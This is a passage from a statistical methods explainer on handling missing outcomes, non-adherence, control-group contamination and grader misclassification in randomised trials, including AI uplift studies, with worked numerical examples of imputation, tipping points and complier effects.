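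The method can also do the opposite, as an invented example shows. Suppose patients lose one point a month on a memory scale and the drug does nothing to slow this. Everyone on the placebo stays for a year and loses 12 points. In the drug group, 30% leave after three months because of side effects, and the analysis records a loss of only 3 points for each of them. The drug group's average loss is then 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3 points, so the drug seems to save 2.7 points when it saves none. In an illness from which people usually recover, the method would make early leavers look too ill, and the error would make the drug look worse than it is.

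Filling every gap with the group's average makes the result look more precise than it is. In the course trial, filling 20 gaps with a score of 54 would reduce the standard error from 1.5 to 1.34, which is lower than the 1.41 that complete data would give.

### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rules

Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1978, avoids this problem. It has three steps.

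1. The statistician fits a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded data, then uses it to create several complete datasets. For each dataset, the computer first draws a plausible version of the model, because the data don't determine the model exactly. It then draws a value for each missing person, including random variation, because people with the same records still differ.
2. The statistician runs the planned analysis on each completed dataset.
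3. Rubin's rules combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the separate estimates.

The final variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts, which *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) writes out. With *M* completed datasets, the total is

*V* = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*.

*W* is the average of the variances from the separate analyses and represents the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing. *B* is the variance of the estimates across the datasets and represents the uncertainty due to the missing outcomes. The factor 1 + 1/*M* allows for the limited number of datasets.

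Suppose five completed versions of the course trial give effects of 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.6 points, each with a variance of 2.0. The average is 4.0. The squared distances from it add up to 0.8, so *B* = 0.8/4 = 0.2. The total variance is 2.0 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 2.24, and its square root is 1.5. This matches the standard error from the 80 course members and 100 controls who sat the test, because the model had no other information. Multiple imputation improves on analysing only those people when the researchers have recorded entry scores, attendance or anything else that predicts the missing results.

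In *Information‐anchored sensitivity analysis*, Cro, Carpenter and Kenward (2018) write that five or ten imputed datasets are enough for a reasonably accurate answer, but they recommend at least 50 to 100 when the result matters more. Rubin's rules also require the imputation model and the planned analysis to make compatible assumptions about the data, a condition called *congeniality*. When these assumptions conflict, the calculated variance can be too large or too small, as *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* (2019) explains.

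### Delta adjustment and the tipping point

Standard multiple imputation assumes that outcomes are missing at random. To test that assumption, the statistician can add a fixed amount, *delta*, to every imputed value and repeat the analysis. Delta is the assumed difference between missing and observed outcomes among otherwise similar people. A delta of zero is the same as assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

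The effect on the result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction *m* of a group is missing, the observed members average *A*, and the missing ones would have averaged *A* + delta. The average for the whole group is

(1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × (*A* + delta) = *A* + *m* × delta.

The group's average therefore shifts by *m* × delta. Since the treatment effect is the treated group's average minus the control group's, it shifts by

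(*m* × delta in the treated group) − (*m* × delta in the control group).

In the course trial, *m* is 0.2 in the treated group and zero in the control group. The lower end of the 95% interval is 4.0 − 1.96 × 1.5 = 1.06. It reaches zero when 0.2 × delta = −1.06, or delta = −5.3. The result therefore reaches its tipping point for statistical significance if absent course members would have scored 5.3 points less than the main analysis assumes.

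| Delta for absent course members | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (missing at random) | 4.0 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 to 6.4 |
| −5.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 to 5.9 |
| −10 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| −20 | 0.0 | −2.9 to 2.9 |

The estimate itself reaches zero only at a delta of −20. Researchers can also find the delta at which the effect becomes too small to matter in practice, which may be more useful than either figure.

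These calculations hold the standard error at 1.5, but it rises slightly as delta moves further from zero, because scores vary more in a group of 80 higher scorers and 20 lower ones. Applying Cro and colleagues' formula for the increase moves the tipping point from −5.3 to about −5.2.

When both groups lose people, one delta is not enough, because equal shifts in the two groups cancel out. The National Research Council recommends repeating the test over a range of pairs, one delta for each group, and plotting the results. Researchers can also use different deltas within a group. *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials*, written for trials that the pandemic disrupted, points out that different participants may need different assumptions. For example, a delta of zero might suit people whose clinic closed, but not people who stopped answering the phone.

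With a yes-or-no outcome, subtracting a fixed amount could push a probability below zero, so statisticians usually multiply the odds by a fixed factor instead. If half the observed people succeed, their odds are 1. Halving the odds for the missing people gives them a one-in-three chance of success. The one-fifth threshold in the e-cigarette trial was a tipping point of this kind.

When outcomes are measured repeatedly, delta can accumulate across missed visits. In the version Cro and colleagues describe, someone who misses two visits gets twice the adjustment at the second. In *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data*, Troendle, Sur and colleagues (2025) found it critical for the imputation model to include each person's most recent earlier measurement.

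### Who decides whether a delta is plausible?

A tipping point is only useful if somebody can judge whether the true delta might lie beyond it. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, written for a trial of therapies for aphasia (loss of language, usually after a stroke), commits the researchers in advance to considering the result equivocal if plausible deltas can overturn it. The rule is sound, but it leaves open which deltas count as plausible. Researchers who decide that after seeing the tipping point can always dismiss a delta that overturns their result as implausible.

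One solution is to ask people who know the participants. Mason, Gomes and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*, did this for IMPROVE, a trial of emergency treatment for a burst abdominal aneurysm. The trial compared open surgery with a strategy of repairing the artery from inside where possible. Three months later, 21% of surviving patients had not completed a quality-of-life questionnaire.

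Mason and colleagues invited 46 surgeons, nurses and trial coordinators to use an online tool, and 26 did. The tool showed them the score of Alfred, a cartoon patient who had open surgery and returned his questionnaire. These 26 then set sliders to the most likely score for Bill, a similar patient who did not return the questionnaire, and to how unsure they were. They did the same for Chris, a non-responder in the other group.

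The paper includes a worked example with a hypothetical expert. Patients who replied average 0.76 with the newer strategy and 0.69 with open surgery, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. The missing fractions are 18% and 24%, and the expert's deltas are −0.01 and −0.05. The effect becomes

(0.76 − 0.18 × 0.01) − (0.69 − 0.24 × 0.05) = 0.08,

compared with 0.07 from the observed data alone. It increases because this expert thinks the missing surgical patients are doing particularly badly.

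The real experts' answers had a similar effect. The estimated benefit was 0.062 if outcomes were missing at random, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.130. Using the experts' pooled opinions raised the estimate to 0.076 and made the interval nearly twice as wide, from −0.054 to 0.198. Much of the extra width came from disagreement among the experts. On a scale multiplied by 100, nurses thought that surgical patients who didn't reply were on average 6 points better off than those who did, while doctors thought they were 9 points worse off.

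The exercise had weaknesses that a later trial could avoid. It took place after the trial's results were published, and 21 of the 26 experts said that the newer strategy had done better. Part of the tool's wording may also have led experts to describe how much individual patients vary, instead of their own uncertainty about the average, which the analysis needed. That would make the final interval too wide. Mason and colleagues recommend clearer wording and asking experts before anyone knows the results.

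They prefer expert opinion to a tipping point because it allows for uncertainty about delta and produces one overall estimate. A tipping point takes less work, though, and lets readers apply their own judgement, so it suits a trial whose readers are likely to disagree about the missing outcomes. Expert opinion is more useful when someone has to decide from a single number and the experts have met the participants.

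A third option, sometimes available, is to track down some of the missing people and measure them. Mason and colleagues caution that this works only if the outcome has not changed in the meantime. That assumption would be doubtful for a test of newly learnt skills.

### Borrowing results from the control group

In the course trial, a delta of −5.3 is more than half a standard deviation and larger than the course's whole estimated benefit. An absent member who gained nothing from the course would be only 4 points behind the members who stayed, if they were otherwise alike.

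*Reference-based imputation* formalises this reasoning. The statistician models the missing participants' outcomes on those of another group in the trial, usually the controls, and so does not have to choose a number. The method suits treatments whose benefit is likely to fade once people stop, but makes little sense for patients who leave because they have recovered.

The versions differ when people have earlier measurements. Suppose the course also had a halfway test. Controls averaged 48 halfway and 50 at the end, while course members averaged 51 and 54. One course member scored 55 halfway but has no final score. Assume that, in both groups, each extra point on the halfway test predicts an extra half point at the end.

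| Assumption | What it means for her | Predicted final score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | She progresses like the course members who stayed | 54 + 0.5 × (55 − 51) = 56 |
| Copy increments in reference | From halfway on, she gains what controls gain | 53 + 0.5 × (55 − 51) = 55 |
| Copy reference | She was effectively a control throughout | 50 + 0.5 × (55 − 48) = 53.5 |
| Last mean carried forward | Her group's average stays where it was halfway | 51 + 0.5 × (55 − 51) = 53 |
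| Jump to reference | She loses the course's benefit as soon as she leaves | 50 + 0.5 × (55 − 51) = 52 |

*Copy reference* gives her a higher imputed score than *jump to reference* because it assumes her good halfway score reflects her own ability, and that some of this advantage will last. *Jump to reference* assumes part of her halfway score came from the course, and removes that part.

In an uplift trial, jump to reference assumes that people who left the AI group would have performed like people without AI. This moves the estimate towards zero. If researchers are worried that the trial has missed a dangerous effect, they also need an analysis that assumes the people who left the AI group would have done better than those who stayed.

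### The dispute over the standard error

Without the halfway test, jump to reference gives an effect of 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 points in the course trial, because the 20 absent members contribute no benefit. Statisticians agree on that estimate but disagree about its precision.

Rubin's rules give a standard error of about 1.5 and an interval from 0.2 to 6.2. Another approach is to calculate how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the whole trial. The estimate is always 0.8 times the observed difference, so it varies only about 0.8 times as much. This gives a standard error of about 1.2 and an interval from 0.8 to 5.6.

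The second figure is smaller than 1.41, the standard error if everyone had sat the test, and it keeps shrinking as more course members leave. If 90 of the 100 left, it would be about a third of a point. Cro and colleagues argue that a sensitivity analysis should almost never become more certain as data are lost. They want it to be *information-anchored*, meaning that missing data remove the same proportion of information as in the main analysis. They show, using theory and simulations, that Rubin's rules come close to this, at least until about 40% of the treated group has left.

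Bartlett (2021), in *Reference based multiple imputation*, accepts the principle but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the greater precision follows from the assumption, because if we know that leavers resemble controls, each extra leaver makes us surer that the overall effect is small. He thinks anyone who finds that absurd should drop the assumption, not change the variance. He adds that Rubin's rules here produce fewer false positives than intended, and so miss real effects. He recommends a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the trial's participants, imputes the gaps in each and measures how much the estimates vary.

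Bartlett is right about how the estimate behaves, but his standard error makes jump to reference a weak test of significance. In this simple trial, the estimate and the standard error both shrink by about a fifth, so the p-value stays at about 0.008. It would stay there however many course members left, as long as the observed ratio of effect to standard error was the same. Judged by Morris and colleagues' second question, such an analysis cannot challenge the claim that the course works at all, because it can only change the estimated size of the effect. With Rubin's rules, the p-value rises to about 0.03. The analysis plan should therefore say which standard error the researchers will use, so that they cannot choose afterwards based on the result they prefer.

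### Modelling who goes missing

Delta adjustment and reference-based imputation both start from how the missing people would have scored. Statisticians call these *pattern-mixture models*. A *selection model* starts from the other end and specifies how a person's outcome affects their chance of going missing. In a simple version,

log odds of being missing = *h* + *a* × outcome,

where the statistician chooses *a* and estimates *h* from the data. If *a* is zero, outcomes are missing at random. If it is negative, people with low scores are more likely to be missing. The analysis then gives extra weight to observed people of the kind who tend to disappear.

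The two approaches can express the same assumption. If observed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, then delta equals 100 × *a*. The tipping point of −5.3 then corresponds to *a* = −0.053, so the odds of missing the test rise by about 70% for each 10-point drop in the score a person would have got. A teacher who knows why students skip tests might find these odds easier to judge than a delta.

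Most people don't, and the National Research Council counts this against selection models. These models also tend to produce larger standard errors, but they can easily use many kinds of additional information about participants. They suit trials in which researchers know more about why people leave than about what their outcomes would have been. If a statistician also estimated *a* from the data, the answer would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, as Cro and colleagues point out.

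### Best cases, worst cases and Lee bounds

Researchers can avoid choosing a delta by calculating the most extreme results that the missing data allow. In the pass-or-fail version of the course trial, where each group lost 10%, the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of this range is always the sum of the percentages missing in the two groups.

White and colleagues consider such bounds suitable when few yes-or-no outcomes are missing. If the estimate supports the conclusion at both bounds, it does so under any assumption about the missing outcomes, although the researchers must still allow for chance. When more data are missing or the scale is wider, the bounds are rarely narrow enough to support a conclusion. The effect would be −6.8 points if the 20 absent course members had all scored 0 on the 100-point test, and 13.2 points if they had all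 scored 100.

Researchers often report only one extreme. *Non-inferiority trials* reviewed trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. Of the 56 trials that reported filling in missing outcomes, 19 used a worst-case assumption alone and three used both a best and a worst case. A single extreme doesn't give a range, and in this kind of trial it may not be cautious, because treating everyone with a missing outcome alike can make the two groups look more similar.

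*Lee bounds*, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, are narrower because they rely on an extra assumption. Lee was studying how a US job-training programme affected wages, which exist only for people who have a job. His method assumes that the treatment can cause some people's outcomes to go missing, or cause some to be observed that otherwise wouldn't be, but not both. The statistician then trims the group with more observed outcomes until the same proportion remains in each group.

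In the course trial, all the controls took the test but only 80% of course members did. If the course made some people skip the test and led nobody to take it who would otherwise have skipped it, then 20% of the controls would have skipped it had they been on the course. Nobody knows which ones, so the statistician tries both extremes. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the 20 highest-scoring controls lowers the control average to 46.5 and makes the effect 7.5 points, while removing the 20 lowest-scoring raises the average to 53.5 and makes the effect 0.5 points. These two effects are the bounds, before any allowance for chance.

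Lee bounds describe the effect only among people who would sit the test whichever group they were in. These people form a principal stratum, so if the main estimand covers everyone randomised, Lee bounds are a supplementary analysis. They are most useful when one group clearly loses more people than the other and the treatment is the obvious reason. They can mislead if a course drives some people away and persuades others to stay, because the two groups might then lose equal numbers and the method would trim nothing, even though different kinds of people had left.

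### A trial of training for peer reviewers

Cro and colleagues applied several of these methods to a trial that the *British Medical Journal* ran among its peer reviewers, the experts who assess papers before publication. Each of the 609 participants first reviewed one paper. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no training, face-to-face training or a self-taught package. Two to three months later, the journal sent everyone a second paper. The researchers scored each review from 1 to 5 on an eight-item scale.

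The self-taught group scored 0.237 points higher than the untrained group on the second paper. But some people never returned a second review, and in the self-taught group a disproportionate number of them had written poor first reviews. The main analysis adjusted for first-review scores, but it could not account for the possibility that these people had also ignored their training materials.

In *Eliciting and using expert opinions about dropout bias in randomized controlled trials* (2007), White, Carpenter and colleagues had asked 20 editors and other staff at the journal to estimate how this trial's missing reviews would have compared with the others. The pooled estimate was a delta of −0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Cro and colleagues used it once as a fixed number and once with its full uncertainty, and applied it only to the self-taught group.

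| Assumption about missing second reviews | Effect of self-taught training | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random (main analysis) | 0.237 | 0.070 | 0.001 |
| Missing at random, by multiple imputation | 0.234 | 0.071 | 0.001 |
| Copy reference: missing reviewers resemble the untrained | 0.172 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Delta fixed at −0.21 | 0.189 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Delta uncertain, as the experts described it | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

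The first two rows agree because they make the same assumption. The copy-reference and fixed-delta analyses reduce the effect by about a fifth to a quarter but leave it statistically significant. The last row has almost the same estimate as the one before it, but the experts' uncertainty nearly doubles the standard error. Cro and colleagues calculate that this loses 70% of the information that remained.

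The published figures also allow a rough tipping-point calculation. The fixed delta of −0.21 lowered the estimate by 0.045, which implies that about 21% of the self-taught group's reviews were missing. The result would then stop being significant at a delta of about −0.44. If the experts' opinions follow a bell curve, they put the probability of a more negative delta at roughly 30%. The benefit is therefore likely but unproven if we trust the experts, though a reader who thinks these 20 people were unsure and guessing about absent colleagues may prefer the fixed delta. Either way, the gain is small on a scale of 1 to 5. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, also rated this trial at high risk of bias from dropouts.

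### Including everyone randomised

Intention-to-treat analysis is supposed to include everyone, and researchers have sometimes filled in missing values just to satisfy that rule. White and colleagues argue that this gets the priorities wrong. Someone with no measurements after randomisation can contribute to the result only through an assumption, so including them adds no evidence. They propose a strategy with four parts:

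1. Try to follow up everyone randomised, even people who stop treatment.
2. For the main analysis, use all the observed data and a method that is valid under a plausible assumption about the missing data.
3. Run sensitivity analyses that depart from that assumption.
4. Account for everyone randomised, at least in the sensitivity analyses.

White and colleagues illustrate their approach with a trial of an obesity drug that measured people up to nine times over 20 weeks. The main analysis carried each person's last recorded weight forward and left out three people who had no measurements after randomisation. The trial's own sensitivity analysis assumed that data were missing at random. White and colleagues suggest testing the doubtful assumption directly, by supposing that people who left returned to their starting weight, that they regained half of what they had lost, or that they regained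 more in the drug group than in the control groups. These analyses could include the three excluded people by making similar assumptions about their weight.

The current CONSORT guide allows much the same approach. Hopewell and colleagues say that when few outcomes are missing, the main analysis can use everyone with an observed outcome, as long as sensitivity analyses explore other assumptions and include everyone randomised.

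Many trials do not test their assumptions about missing data. *Handling missing data in RCTs*, an earlier review of leading medical journals, found that 27 trials (35%) reported a sensitivity analysis for missing data. The reviewers classified 11 of these as assuming that data were missing completely at random and 15 as assuming that they were missing at random, so hardly any tested the assumption most likely to be wrong, that data are missing at random. In Tan and colleagues' more recent sample, 95 of the 118 trials ran a sensitivity analysis for missing data, but only 14 of them used delta adjustment or reference-based imputation. The conclusion changed in two of the 14. Nine trials in the sample used a delta in either their main or their sensitivity analysis, and only two gave any reason for the value they chose.

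## What if participants do not keep to the treatment they were assigned?

A trial can mislead even when it measures every participant's outcome, because people do not always take the treatment they were assigned. *Non-adherence* means that a participant does not receive the assigned treatment in full. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* points out that it can happen in both groups. In an uplift trial, some people with access to an AI system never open it, and some people in the control group use a chatbot when they should be working without one. Chatbot use in the control group is called *contamination*.

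Suppose researchers assign 100 people to work with an AI system and 100 to work without it, then set everyone the same test. Each group has 80 stronger participants, of whom 55% would pass without AI, and 20 weaker ones, of whom 30% would. The stronger participants in the AI group use the system, which raises their pass rate to 65%. The weaker ones find it confusing and give up, so their pass rate stays at 30%. Nobody in the control group gets access.

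In the AI group, 58 participants pass (52 stronger and 6 weaker), compared with 50 in the control group, so the intention-to-treat estimate is 8 percentage points. This is the effect of getting access to the system, like the effect of an invitation in the aneurysm trial. It understates the effect of using the system, because the average includes 20 people who gained nothing. It is still a causal effect, because assignment to the AI group caused the eight extra passes. Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues (2013) go too far when they write, in *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, that the intention-to-treat effect is not causal.

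### Leaving out the people who gave up

Many researchers also report a per-protocol analysis, which here would leave out the 20 people who gave up. A few use an as-treated analysis, which would count those 20 with the controls because they worked without AI.

| Analysis | Who is compared | Pass rates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | All 100 assigned to AI and all 100 controls | 58% and 50% | 8 |
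| Per-protocol | The 80 AI users and all 100 controls | 65% and 50% | 15 |
| As-treated | The 80 AI users and all 120 non-users | 65% and 46.7% | 18.3 |
| True effect among users | The 80 AI users and the 80 similar controls | 65% and 55% | 10 |

The per-protocol analysis removes the weaker participants from the AI group but not from the control group, whose 20 weaker members had no confusing system to abandon. Even if the AI had no effect, its 80 users would pass at their usual rate of 55%, and the analysis would show a 5-point benefit.

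The direction of the error depends on which participants don't keep to their assigned treatment. If the strongest participants ignored the AI because they didn't need it, a per-protocol analysis would exclude them and make the AI look less helpful than it is. Researchers who had recorded everyone's ability could compare participants of similar ability. Often, though, something they did not record, such as patience, affects both whether people persist with a treatment and how well they do. In that case, neither exclusion nor ordinary statistical adjustment removes the bias, according to *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome*, which analyses a trial in surgery.

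### The complier average causal effect

The last row of the table needs information that researchers don't have, because they can't tell which controls would have used the AI. They can still estimate the effect by working out how many such controls there are. Seuc and colleagues divide participants into four types:

- *Compliers* use the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise.
- *Always-takers* use it whichever group they are in.
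- *Never-takers* don't use it in either group.
- *Defiers* do the opposite of what the researchers assign.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average of the effects of assignment on these four types, weighted by their numbers. Now make two assumptions. One is that there are no defiers. The other, which statisticians call the *exclusion restriction*, is that assignment affects results only by changing whether people use the treatment. Always-takers and never-takers then perform equally well in either group, so the whole difference comes from the compliers:

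intention-to-treat effect = proportion of compliers × effect among compliers.

The users in the AI group are compliers and always-takers, and any users in the control group are always-takers. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives the proportion of compliers, so

complier average causal effect = intention-to-treat effect / (uptake in the AI group − uptake in the control group).

In the example, this is 8 points / (80% − 0%) = 10 points, which matches the true effect among users.

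The division also widens the confidence interval. The intention-to-treat interval runs from −5.8 to 21.8 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives −7.2 to 27.2. The p-value stays at about 0.25. The protocol for a trial of online breastfeeding support, *Impact of telelactation services on breastfeeding outcomes among Black and Latinx parents*, gives maximising statistical power as one reason for choosing this kind of analysis. The division can't increase power, because it enlarges the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor.

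For the same reason, the complier effect is a poor check on whether a treatment works at all. It is a supplementary analysis, because it answers a different question from the intention-to-treat analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is inconsistent about this. It recommends the complier effect as a "sensitivity check" on the intention-to-treat analysis in one guideline, but states in an appendix that the effects of assignment and of actual use are distinct estimands.

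The complier effect also does not describe what would happen if everyone used the AI. *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, a trial in Madagascar, states that this would require the extra assumption that people who did not take up the service would have responded like those who did. Without such an assumption, researchers can only calculate bounds. In the invented trial, 30% of the never-takers pass without AI. Anywhere from none to all of them might pass with AI, so the average effect on all 100 people could be anything from 2 to 22 points.

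### If assignment itself changes performance

The exclusion restriction is easiest to defend when nobody knows who is in which group. Seuc and colleagues apply it to a World Health Organization trial of calcium tablets, in which neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking calcium and who was taking a placebo. In an uplift trial, people know whether they are talking to an AI system. Controls may be discouraged at not getting the system, or work harder to prove they can manage without it. If the AI group also gets a training session, even people who never open the system may learn something useful from the session.

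Researchers can test the assumption by supposing that assignment changes everyone's result by *d* points, apart from any effect of using the AI. The complier effect then becomes

(intention-to-treat effect − *d*) / difference in uptake.

| Assumed direct effect of assignment, *d* | Complier effect in the invented trial |
|---|---|
| −2 points (controls work harder) | 12.5 points |
| 0 (the usual assumption) | 10 points |
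| 2 points (controls lose heart) | 7.5 points |
| 8 points | 0 points |

This is a true sensitivity analysis, because every row estimates the effect of use among compliers. Someone who believes that AI use helped compliers has to believe that the direct effect was below 8 points. Researchers who would rather not choose single values of *d* can describe their uncertainty about it with a probability distribution. *Methods for estimating complier average causal effects for cost‐effectiveness analysis* outlines this approach and warns that the answer may then depend heavily on the distribution chosen.

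Low uptake magnifies the error that a direct effect of assignment causes in the complier estimate, because the direct effect is also divided by the difference in uptake. In *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing*, a surge in cases meant that ordinary staff handled 80.55% of the cases assigned to the language-matching team, while that team handled 1.75% of the control cases. The difference in uptake was only 17.7 percentage points, so an unnoticed direct effect of 2 points would distort the complier estimate by about 11 points. The researchers argued that a large direct effect was unlikely, since patients did not know they were in a pilot.

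The assumption about defiers matters too. Angrist and Imbens (1995) showed in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that random assignment and the exclusion restriction are not enough to identify a meaningful average effect. Researchers also need a condition on how assignment changes people's behaviour, such as there being no defiers. Suppose 70% of participants are compliers who gain 10 points from AI, and 10% are defiers who gain 30. The intention-to-treat effect is 7 − 3 = 4 points and the difference in uptake is 60 percentage points, so the formula gives 4 / 0.6 = 6.7 points, less than either group gains. If the defiers also gained 10 points, the formula would give the right answer. A few defiers bias the estimate only slightly unless AI affects them very differently from compliers.

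### Measuring who used the treatment

Measurements of how many participants used AI can also be wrong. Suppose a trial has an intention-to-treat effect of 6 points, and 90% of the AI group used the system. In a questionnaire, 10% of the control group report using AI, but based on their browser records, 30% appear to have used it. The complier effect is 6/(0.9 − 0.1) = 7.5 points using the questionnaire and 6/(0.9 − 0.3) = 10 points using the browser records. Comparing the two estimates is a sensitivity analysis, because only the measurement of use differs.

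Changing the definition of a user is riskier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliant if they used their assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. Suppose 60 people in the AI group use it for every task and gain 10 points each, 20 use it for half their tasks and gain 5, and 20 never use it. The intention-to-treat effect is 7 points. Under the 80% rule, uptake is 60% and the formula gives 7/0.6 ≈ 11.7 points, more than anyone gained. The rule counts the people who used the AI for half their tasks as non-users although they benefited, which violates the exclusion restriction. Counting everyone who used the AI at all as a user gives 7/0.8 = 8.75 points, the correct average for those 80 people.

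The same problem arises in drug trials. In STEP 1, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, about 74% of the treated group adhered at all 12 time points. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data*, which reanalyses the trial, warns that the exclusion restriction depends heavily on how researchers define adherence. A patient who missed one period would probably still have lost weight because of the drug.

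### Secret use in the control group

Contamination, where control participants use the AI, shrinks the difference between groups in a predictable way. Suppose 40% of people pass a test without AI and 60% pass with it, so the true effect is 20 points. If half the control group uses the AI and benefits fully, the control pass rate rises to 50%, halfway between 40% and 60%. The measured effect is then 10 points.

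With 100 people in each group, the confidence interval would run from 6.4 to 33.6 points in the uncontaminated trial and from −3.7 to 23.7 in the contaminated one. Researchers who know that half the controls cheated can remove the bias by dividing the estimate by 100% − 50%, which recovers the 20 points. This doesn't restore the lost precision, because the division also doubles the width of the interval, which then runs from −7.4 to 47.4.

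It also assumes that the controls used an equally helpful system. If they used a weaker chatbot that added only 10 points, the control pass rate would be 45% and the measured effect would be 15 points. Dividing by 50% would give 30 points, well above the true effect.

When researchers don't know how many controls cheated by using the AI, they can look for a tipping point, the share of cheaters at which the conclusion would change. An observed effect of 10 points implies a true effect of 13.3 if a quarter of the controls cheated, 20 if half did and 40 if three-quarters did. A developer that would add safeguards at 15 points could ask whether a third of the controls might have cheated, since the true effect would then reach that threshold.

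Most evidence on how often contamination occurs comes from other fields. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covered 234 trials of mental health treatments. Only 23 reported what proportion of controls had received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of these trials ranged from 5% to 33%. A true effect of 20 points would appear as 17.4 with 13% contamination and as 13.4 with 33%. Most of these treatments, such as courses of therapy, are much harder to obtain secretly than a chatbot, so the figures may be too low for uplift trials.

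The interview study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, May 2026 version) lists several remedies. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI websites on the network, and monitor what the control group does. They can also let participants admit to cheating after the trial without penalty. Paying participants for good results makes the task more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

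Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest removing participants who broke the rules. This is a per-protocol analysis and has the same weakness. Suppose the half of the control group that cheats is the abler half, with a pass rate of 50% without AI compared with 30% for the rest, and that using AI adds 20 points for everyone. With the cheaters included, the estimated effect is 10 points. Without them, the control pass rate falls to 30% and the estimated effect rises to 30 points. It is better to keep the cheaters in the analysis and use their admissions to estimate uptake.

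### When participants share what they learn

A control participant can benefit from AI without using it. *Spillover* occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's result, for example when someone in the AI group shares a useful method with a control participant. Suppose this raises the control group's pass rate by 4 points in a trial where the true effect is 20 points. The observed effect is then 16 points. Usage records show that everyone in the AI group used the system and no controls did, so the difference in uptake is 100%, and dividing by it still gives 16. Researchers can only add back an assumed gain from spillover and see how large it must be to change the conclusion.

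One way to limit spillover is *cluster randomisation*, in which chance assigns whole teams or classes, so that people who work together are all in the same group. The complier calculation then requires only that clusters don't affect each other, as *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* notes. The cost is a larger trial, because each extra member of a team adds less information than an unrelated participant would. Magill and colleagues give the factor by which the sample must grow:

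1 + *I* × (*k* − 1),

where *k* is the number of people in each cluster and *I*, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike they are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so a trial that needed 200 people would need 290. A trial with 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, would have only 11 teams and about as much information as 76 people randomised individually.

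Contamination also increases the number of people needed, because smaller effects are harder to detect. If a proportion *c* of the controls use the treatment and benefit fully, the sample must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − *c*)². The factor reaches 1.45 when *c* is 17%, and below that level randomising individuals takes fewer people than randomising these teams. However, the extra participants don't correct the estimate, so a safety team that needs to estimate the full effect of AI use might still prefer to randomise clusters.

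Randomising clusters can also introduce bias. In 39 of the 93 cluster trials that Magill and colleagues reviewed, randomisation came before participants had consented, compared with 6 of the 141 trials that randomised individuals. If people already know that their team will get the AI, enthusiasts may be more willing to join. The review also found four trials that had used both methods. Randomising individuals gave a smaller effect for only 8 of their 21 outcomes, so there was no sign that randomising clusters had prevented much dilution. However, four trials are too few to be conclusive, and biases in the cluster results could have hidden a difference.

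Researchers have cheaper ways to keep controls from receiving the treatment. Thirteen trials in the review held sessions for the two groups at different times or places, and three arranged appointments so that participants would not meet in the waiting room. Two promised controls the treatment at the end of the trial, which would suit an uplift study because it gives people a reason to wait. Uplift studies should not run one whole group months after the other, though, because AI systems and people's skill at using them change quickly. Alternating sessions within the same few weeks would keep the groups apart without giving them different technology.

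## What if the scoring or the statistical model is wrong?

Researchers who keep the two groups apart still have to score everyone's work and choose a statistical model to compare the scores. Graders make mistakes, and any statistical model is a simplification. If the researchers test many outcomes, some differences will also look significant by chance.

### Mistakes that affect both groups equally

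Two numbers describe how well a grader separates successes from failures. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of true successes that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the percentage of true failures that the grader fails. If *R* is a group's true success rate, then

observed success rate = *R* × sensitivity + (1 − *R*) × (1 − specificity),

a formula that *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* applies to studies of medical databases.

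*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* gives an invented trial in which 800 of 1,000 treated people truly respond, compared with 400 of 1,000 controls. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the researchers will record these results:

| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as success | 740 (720 true successes, 20 true failures) | 420 (360 true successes, 60 true failures) |
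| Recorded as failure | 260 (80 true successes, 180 true failures) | 580 (40 true successes, 540 true failures) |

The difference between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.76. Applying the formula to each group and subtracting gives a general rule:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the error rates are the same in both groups, a grader who does better than guessing will, on average, shrink a real difference but won't create or reverse one. Researchers who know the error rates can divide the observed difference by the factor in brackets, here 0.8, to recover the true difference. As with contamination, the division widens the confidence interval.

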